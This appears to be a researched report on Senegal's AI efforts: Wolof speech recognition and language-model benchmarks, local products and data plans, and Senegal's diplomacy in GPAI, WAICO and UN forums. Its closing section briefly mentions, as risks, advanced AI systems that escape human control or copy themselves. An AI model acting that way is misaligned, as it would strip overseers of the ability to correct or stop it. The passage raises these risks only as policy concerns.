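Modern Wolof speech recognition began in 2016, when Elodie Gauthier and colleagues released 18,000 recorded utterances, a little over 21 hours, and used them to build one of the first Wolof recognisers. Gauthier's later Kallaama project added transcribed Wolof, Pulaar and Sereer speech about farming. The pan-African research network Masakhane included Wolof in its text benchmarks, which test whether a system can find names in a sentence or label nouns and verbs. These benchmarks were valuable as a first public measure, but the Wolof test for names is small enough that scores vary by chance.

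Newer collections are larger or closer to real use. *WolBanking77* (2025) contains about 10,000 customer questions in French and Wolof and more than four hours of speech. It is based on an English banking dataset with known labelling errors, so some of its labels may be wrong too. Google's Waxal project released about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in 14 African languages. The Wolof recordings did not match their transcripts and were unusable until GalsenAI repaired them.

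*Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages* (Sy, Doucouré and colleagues, 2025) starts with untranscribed speech because transcription is slow and expensive. The researchers collected 1.4 terabytes of Wolof audio from the web, separated the voices from music and from each other, and discarded poor recordings, which left 860 hours. They used this audio to continue training HuBERT, a model that learns the patterns of speech by predicting hidden parts of a recording. They then used 98 hours of transcribed speech from five datasets to train the model to transcribe.

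The model trained on 860 hours of Wolof had a word error rate of 35.65% on 18 hours of held-out speech. The original HuBERT, given the same transcription training, scored 39.48%, and a version that Orange had trained on 65,000 hours of African speech scored 41.11%. For Wolof, training on 860 hours of the language worked better than training on a far larger mixture. Adding a Wolof language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow each other, cut the error rate to 29.09%. The character error rate was about half that, so many of the wrong words were probably close to the right ones.

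Other developers have adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to produce models such as *Whosper-large-v2* and AI Hub Sénégal's *Kiriku ASR* (2026). The table lists their figures alongside those that Mbaye and colleagues report for commercial systems and for M-Kiriku, another AI Hub Sénégal model. FLEURS is a public test of read sentences in 102 languages.

| System | Word error rate in Wolof | Test |
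|---|---|---|
| M-Kiriku | 8.56% | FLEURS, according to Mbaye and colleagues |
| Kiriku ASR | 20.70% | Not stated |
| Whosper-large-v2 | 23.45% | Developers' own |
| HuBERT with a Wolof language model | 29.09% | Parts of five datasets |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 40.7% | FLEURS |
| Gemini Flash 2 | 48.4% | FLEURS |
| Whisper large-v3, not adapted | 97.4% | FLEURS |

These error rates are not directly comparable because the tests differ. A competition organised by the Senegalese company Baamtu had already produced an 11% error rate by 2021, which shows how much the results depend on the recordings. Mbaye and colleagues conclude that local adaptation matters more than the scale of the large companies. This is convincing as a general point, since Whisper gets almost every word wrong until it is trained on Wolof. The size of the lead is less certain, because M-Kiriku's 8.56% is less than half the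 error rate of its sister model, and Derguene Mbaye, the survey's lead author, runs GalsenAI, a member of the federation that built both models. The commercial systems are also old by now, and the latest ones may do much better.

Basilwango and colleagues collected 750 Wolof phrases about maternal health and used them to adapt a Whisper model, reducing its word error rate from 46.5% to 23.2%. They also measured errors in the medical terms separately, a sensible test for any health assistant, since which words a model gets wrong may matter more in practice than its average error rate.

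### Translation and language models

The best result for a French-to-Wolof system developed in Senegal is 26.38 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Its developers adapted an existing multilingual model using 175,000 sentence pairs. One earlier system's results were inflated because about 60% of its test sentences also appeared in its training data. Mbaye and colleagues think more text on health, law and education would now help more than larger models.

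Google Translate added Wolof in 2024, and DeepL now offers it too. Lecorvé and colleagues asked two native speakers to judge 50 of Google's translations into Wolof, and their scores averaged 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. The test was small, but the results were good enough for Orange to use Google Translate to produce much of its own training data.

Orange, whose Senegalese subsidiary is the country's leading telecommunications operator, published its Wolof language models in October 2026. Its researchers began with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained five sizes on 446,000 examples, about 109 million tokens. The examples include instructions and conversations the researchers translated into Wolof, pairs of French and Wolof sentences, and English examples of how to use software tools. They then averaged the larger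 models' parameters with those of earlier versions so that the models would keep more of their original skills.

The evaluation covered 63 tasks, 35 of them involving Wolof. A score of 0 is what random answers would achieve, and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | Understanding Wolof | Writing Wolof | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, before adaptation | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Orange's Wolof 14B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
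| Oolel 7B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Oolel is an earlier open Wolof model from Soynade Research, which also worked on the HuBERT project. Both adapted models beat GPT-5 at writing Wolof, although GPT-5 is far more capable overall. A Gemini model graded many of the free-form Wolof answers, which might have favoured Gemini, but native speakers accepted 95% of a sample of its grades.

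Twelve Wolof speakers also compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 67% chance of winning a comparison, Orange's 8-billion-parameter model 57% and Oolel 48%. On the quality of the Wolof alone, Gemini and Orange's model were nearly equal, at 60% and 59%. The judges worked for Orange, but hiding the models' names limits any bias from this.

The adaptation made Orange's 14B model much worse at using software tools. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.35, mainly because it tried to use tools when it did not need to. The safety tests were in English, so they do not show how the model handles a harmful request in Wolof. The commercial models in the comparison date from 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since then. Orange's remaining advantage is that companies and ministries can run its models on their own machines, which matters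 under Senegal's new hosting law. However, the free licence covers only non-commercial use.

Ndiaye Dia, who founded the Institut des algorithmes du Sénégal, argues in allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) that Senegal should specialise existing open models with its own data instead of rebuilding one the size of GPT. Orange's results support this. The main training stage of the 14B model would take about two days on Taouey, under the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, but good Wolof data is scarce.

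### Products and pilots

Orange is testing its models in internal customer-service pilots and hopes eventually to serve several million customers, but has not published the results. In 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI and Meta to adapt models to Wolof and Pulaar. The models it released two years later cover only Wolof and are not based on either company's technology.

The best-known Senegalese product is AWA, a voice assistant from the start-up Andakia. It combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, and is meant to let people who cannot read French or English ask about a child's health, the weather or official procedures. Alioune Badara Mbengue, the chief executive, told Socialnetlink in 2025 that companies already used AWA's transcription to analyse thousands of hours of audio, and that a public trial on the messaging service Telegram had been extremely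 popular. He also said a Pulaar version was nearly ready. The company's claims come without an error rate or a number of users, and AWA's closed design makes them hard for outsiders to check.

There is better evidence for Saytù Hemophilie, a much narrower tool. It is a French and Wolof chatbot about haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting properly. Patients, carers and medical staff who tried it gave it 81.7 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. That is a good score, but it does not measure whether the medical answers were correct.

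### The shared translation data

Most of these projects had to collect their own data. Mbaye and colleagues report that researchers in Senegal had not released any of their French–Wolof translation collections, so each new team had to start again. Open data has begun to appear elsewhere. Orange, for example, took 91,000 sentence pairs from a French–Wolof collection that Amadou Alwaly Ndiaye had put online.

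Sen Hub IA plans to solve the problem with a shared "data lake" of translations between French and the national languages. It would cover Wolof, Pulaar and Sereer as well as smaller languages such as Noon, Mancagne and Bassari. Senegalese organisations would contribute suitable data they already hold, and new collection campaigns would add more. AI Hub Sénégal would open the data to the public and govern it, at least at first.

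In May 2025 the programme was still preparing the campaigns. The collection had probably not opened by the time of the 2026 survey, which found only one publicly available, locally made translation dataset, of 1,271 sentence pairs in Wolof and Arabic. It is unclear who would later take over from AI Hub Sénégal. Whoever governs the collection will need rules on consent, because some of the most useful material, such as transcribed research interviews, contains personal data.

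### Pulaar, Sereer and the smaller languages

Pulaar is the best served of the other national languages. It has speech data from Kallaama and Waxal, some text and translation data, and an open synthetic voice from AI Hub Sénégal. Sereer has the Kallaama recordings, but the survey lists no public text collection for it. M-Kiriku transcribes both languages, with reported word error rates of 24.45% for Pulaar and 19.80% for Sereer. Pulaar's many dialects may explain why its error rate is higher even though it has more data. The dialects also make it harder to build one product for all Pulaar speakers, but there are enough speakers across West and Central Africa to give companies a commercial reason to try.

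Very few language resources exist for Joola, Mandinka and Soninké. GalsenAI recorded a small set of spoken commands in all six national languages, enough to train a device to recognise single words but not conversation. Mandinka has the best chance of catching up because it is closely related to Bambara, for which researchers are building substantial resources. Joola has several dialects and appears more often on local radio than in writing, so recordings are a more promising starting point than text.

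## Senegal and Francophone Africa in international AI governance

The New Deal Technologique (NDT) aims to shape global AI governance and defend African interests, but Senegal has limited means to pursue this. It has no company building the most advanced models, and its market is too small for foreign developers to change their products to suit its laws. It has to gain influence by joining organisations, speaking in them and finding allies. It has done a good deal of this since 2022, though almost none of it creates legal obligations.

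### The first African member of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of governments that Canada and France proposed in 2018 to promote responsible uses of AI. Senegal was the first African country to join, as it states in its August 2026 paper to the ITU. IGF (2022), a session report from the UN's Internet Governance Forum, records that GPAI welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye at its Tokyo summit on 22 November 2022. None of the 25 earlier members was African. At the time, Macky Sall was still Senegal's president, and his government had not yet published its AI strategy.

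Four years later, Senegal is still the only African state among the 46 countries listed on the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. This makes Senegal prominent, but the other African governments did not choose it to represent them.

GPAI membership carries light obligations. In the declaration GPAI (2022) issued in Tokyo, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding, promised to protect human-centred values and democracy, and opposed unlawful and irresponsible uses of AI. In return, Senegal, which is not an OECD member, now takes part on an equal footing with the United States or France. Admitting a new member requires consensus among existing ones, so Senegal could block an applicant. It could also sponsor one, and a second African member would be good evidence of the leadership it wants to show.

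### The African Union, the Paris summit and the ITU

The African Union's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. The strategy encourages every government to adopt a national plan and leaves implementation to them. Senegal already had a plan by then. It took part as one of 55 members, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Senegal's influence.

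In February 2025 Senegal signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. About sixty governments and organisations signed, including China, India and the African Union Commission, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement lists reducing digital divides as its first priority, which suits Senegal, but sets no deadlines or penalties.

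Senegal sets out its proposals most clearly in a paper it wrote for an ITU study group meeting in October 2026, which offers its approach as "a replicable model for developing countries" with limited resources. The model has three parts. The first is governance, which consists of the 2023 strategy, GPAI membership and the Senegalese Internet Governance Forum, where the state consults companies, researchers and civil society. The other two are SENEGAL-AI, the shared language-model service, and training. ITU study groups collect experience and write guidance, so no country has to follow the model.

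Parts of Senegal's approach would work well in other countries. A consultation forum is cheap, and a country without a supercomputer could run a similar language-model service on a smaller machine. But Senegal is recommending a strategy that nobody has evaluated and a service with no published record of use. Bassene (2026) reported in *IA pour le développement* that the ITU gave Senegal two distinctions in June 2026. Such awards raise a country's profile, but they do not show that others have adopted its approach.

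### Geneva: training centres and a global fund

The UN held its Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On the first day, Senegal co-chaired a session on bridging AI divides through skills, access and digital infrastructure, according to Ndongo's *Dialogue mondial sur l'IA*. On the second day, Samba Diouf, the digital minister, read a joint statement for an international network of centres that teach AI skills.

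Kenya and Saudi Arabia launched the network at the UN General Assembly in 2025, and its members have since held consultations in India, Senegal and Geneva. allAfrica lists the centres that Diouf thanked: they are in Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Niger, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Trinidad and Tobago and Vietnam, with one more hosted by the European Union. The members want to:

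- share expertise and train specialists;
- widen access to data and computing power;
- support local innovation;
- help governments with national AI strategies that serve the UN's development goals.

Here Senegal did speak for an unusually mixed group that includes China, Germany and Japan. But the mandate was narrow, because Diouf represented training centres rather than African or French-speaking governments.

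Diouf called for cooperation that was "concrète, volontaire et inclusive" (concrete, voluntary and inclusive). The first two aims are hard to combine, because concrete help costs money and donors can refuse to contribute to a voluntary system. Diouf therefore welcomed several of the UN secretary-general's financing ideas: a global AI fund, a platform to coordinate donors, and contributions in kind, which could include computing time. He also asked governments, universities, foundations and companies to support the network, though none of them is required to.

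Senegalese expert Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who teaches at the Université numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023–24. The body's final report recommended a global AI fund, a network for developing skills and a regular policy dialogue. Its members served in a personal capacity, so these were not Senegal's proposals, but the government now supports them and all three came up again in Diouf's speech.

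Senegal has tried to create such a fund before. During preparations for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, President Abdoulaye Wade proposed a Digital Solidarity Fund. Public bodies were to ask their technology suppliers to give it 1% of the value of each contract. Few public bodies did, and the fund raised less than its supporters had hoped. A global AI fund that relies on voluntary contributions could easily fall short too.

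### Shanghai: the World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Geneva speech, Diouf was in Shanghai to sign the agreement creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. No country had announced that it would join before 16 July, when 29 countries, ten of them in Africa, signed the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

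*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its aims are international cooperation on AI, global governance, and developing the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The announcement does not cover the points that would matter most to a small member, such as how voting works, who pays and whether members must follow common standards.

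Unlike the declarations in Tokyo and Paris, this is a treaty, which countries must ratify after signing. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to do so, so Senegal had not yet ratified it. Senegal's constitution requires a law before the president can ratify a treaty on an international organisation, which will give the National Assembly a chance to ask about votes, costs and standards. Until it ratifies the treaty, Senegal has only a signatory's general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

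WAICO's practical benefits are still vague. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, CEIAS research fellow Veronika Blablová sees WAICO mostly as a way to group things China already does with individual countries. President Xi Jinping has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system, which could be useful given Senegal's floods.

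China also plans about 5,000 training places through groups such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Excluding China, these four groups have nearly eighty members in total. An even split would give Senegal around 65 places, a small contribution to its national target of 90,000 people.

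### Balanced diplomacy or new dependence

Diallo (2026), a professor of international law in Dakar, argues in *L'Initiative pour la gouvernance mondiale propulse le Sud global vers la modernité* that a few rich countries dominate the writing of AI rules while Africa, with almost a third of UN members, remains a "silent majority". Diallo sees WAICO as a way for Global South countries to bring AI governance back under the UN. China's state news agency published the article, which also praises Chinese policy in general, so it is advocacy. The complaint about representation is still fair, since GPAI has one African member and WAICO had ten on its first day. Diallo also notes that Senegal became a founding member of another Chinese-backed group, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, in December 2025.

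The better argument for balance is Senegal's other partnerships. France, the Gates Foundation and Google all have a part in its digital plans. Bassene reports in *New Deal Technologique* that about two weeks after Shanghai, a Senegalese delegation was in Tokyo for a meeting of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7, a group of rich democracies, started that process. Like Senegal, Brazil and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO.

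In May 2026, before the signing, Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that developing countries were open to working with China, the European Union and the United States to meet their own digital goals, and that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. The second point changed within two months, but the first still fits Senegal well. Blablová adds that American policy on foreign access to AI has been confusing and quick to change, which makes China look like the steadier supplier.

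Critics worry more about the long-term effects of membership than about the treaty's text. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 says that institutions gradually determine what counts as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks. He expects WAICO to make China's state-centred approach seem normal, so that members promote it in more influential forums. Basu similarly expects China to agree positions within WAICO and take them to the UN. If they are right, Senegal would be using its vote to support China's programme while believing it had gained a voice in AI governance.

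Senegal's signing is in some tension with what it told the ITU a month later, when it offered a model that includes its national Internet Governance Forum. WAICO is an organisation of governments, and Caster says China prefers such bodies to forums open to companies and civil society.

WAICO's commercial side may matter more. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Shanghai scholar Shinan Hao says WAICO could give China a "first-mover advantage" in emerging AI markets. Senegal is already exposed, because its national data centre was built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. A government restructuring its debt would also struggle to turn down cheap hardware or free training.

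Senegal is also linked to China through AI models, since Orange based its Wolof models on Alibaba's Qwen. Basu warns that Chinese models may censor political content wherever they run. That is a minor problem for a service about crops but a serious one for a school tutor or a news assistant. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba and other companies whether to keep letting foreigners download their models. If downloads were blocked, Senegal could keep using the copies it has, but they would soon become outdated, and nothing China has announced guarantees WAICO members access to new ones.

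For now the case for balance is stronger, because Senegal has not ratified the treaty, left any other forum or promised to buy anything. This could change without any announcement. The signature will be a weaker sign than how Senegal votes on AI at the UN, whether its positions differ from China's when their interests differ, and who supplies the machines for the sovereign cloud.

### Is there a Francophone African voice?

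The record of French-speaking African states in three international bodies shows little sign that they act together on AI. If they did, they would probably join the same bodies, or at least explain why not. The table draws on the OECD's list, allAfrica's account of the Geneva statement, the ten African members named in ITEdgeNews' *TICON Africa backs global AI cooperation body*, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which covers eight countries that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July.

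| Country | GPAI | WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Network of AI training centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | Member | Signed 16 July | Spoke for the centres |
| Cameroon, DR Congo | No | Signed 16 July | Not named |
| Togo | No | Signed 31 July | Not named |
| Guinea, Niger, Rwanda | No | Did not sign | Host centres |
| Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Burkina Faso | No | Did not sign | Not named |

Senegal is the only country active in all three, and its partners differ in each. French is not an official language in most of WAICO's African founding countries, such as Kenya, Ethiopia, South Africa and Zambia. The network that Diouf spoke for began with Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Senegal's working alliances in AI therefore seem to be based far more on shared needs, such as training and computing, than on a shared language.

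National plans also differ in timing and funding. Benin adopted a strategy for AI and big data in 2023, the same year as Senegal, but it runs only to 2027. Its published budget is about 4.7 billion CFA francs, far less than the cost of the NDT, which has no separate budget for AI. Côte d'Ivoire presented its AI strategy in 2025, together with one on data governance. Burkina Faso has moved away from the organisations through which countries would normally form a common position. It left the West African bloc ECOWAS in January 2025 and two months later, with Mali and Niger, announced its departure from the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie (OIF).

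The OIF is the obvious forum for a joint position. At their October 2024 summit in Villers-Cotterêts, France, its members called for a trustworthy digital space, addressing disinformation and the diversity of languages and cultures online. The call is a shared position in a loose sense, but the whole organisation adopted it, including France, Canada and Belgium, and it is not an African programme for AI.

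The OIF also exists to promote French, and its members' interests differ here. French is already one of the best-served languages in AI. The problem for most Senegalese is that systems work worse in Wolof, Pulaar or Sereer, which more French training data would do little to fix. French speakers do share the obstacle of English dominance at conferences and in research, which GalsenAI's members complained about. A Francophone alliance could usefully press for translation and for research funding in French. Senegal may have more in common with The Gambia on data for national languages, because people there also speak Wolof, Pulaar and Mandinka, although the official language is English.

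### What Senegal asks for, and what it leaves out

Senegal's ministers have consistently called for broad access to AI. In Geneva, Diouf said that stronger skills are essential for every country to share in AI's benefits and governance. On 23 October 2026, the foreign minister, Cheikh Niang, called for a rational, inclusive, fair and humanist use of AI and stressed the UN's role in governing it, according to allAfrica. Speaking at the UN's new building in Diamniadio, he also recalled the NDT's targets for jobs and growth.

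Surprisingly, neither allAfrica's account of the Geneva statement nor its second report, from the newspaper *Le Soleil*, mentions languages, although the government's domestic plans do so repeatedly. This may be because Diouf was reading a text for centres in many countries. Still, Senegal has expertise in this area and could propose something specific, such as public funding for speech data that every country in the network could use.

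The reports of both ministers' speeches also contain nothing about severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, large automated cyberattacks or systems that escape human control. Some of the forums Senegal attends address these risks. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. At the Tokyo meeting, though, Senegal's delegation promoted its vision of sovereign and responsible AI and presented the Senegal AI Factory.

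This emphasis is understandable because Senegal does not build such systems and has few people who could test them, and because the minister was speaking at a session on digital divides. But a country can be harmed by advanced AI without developing it, and attackers have already reached Senegalese state systems. Senegal can also ask for both access and safety. The training centres could teach officials to test a model in Wolof before a ministry or hospital adopts it, a check that even Orange's safety tests did not include.
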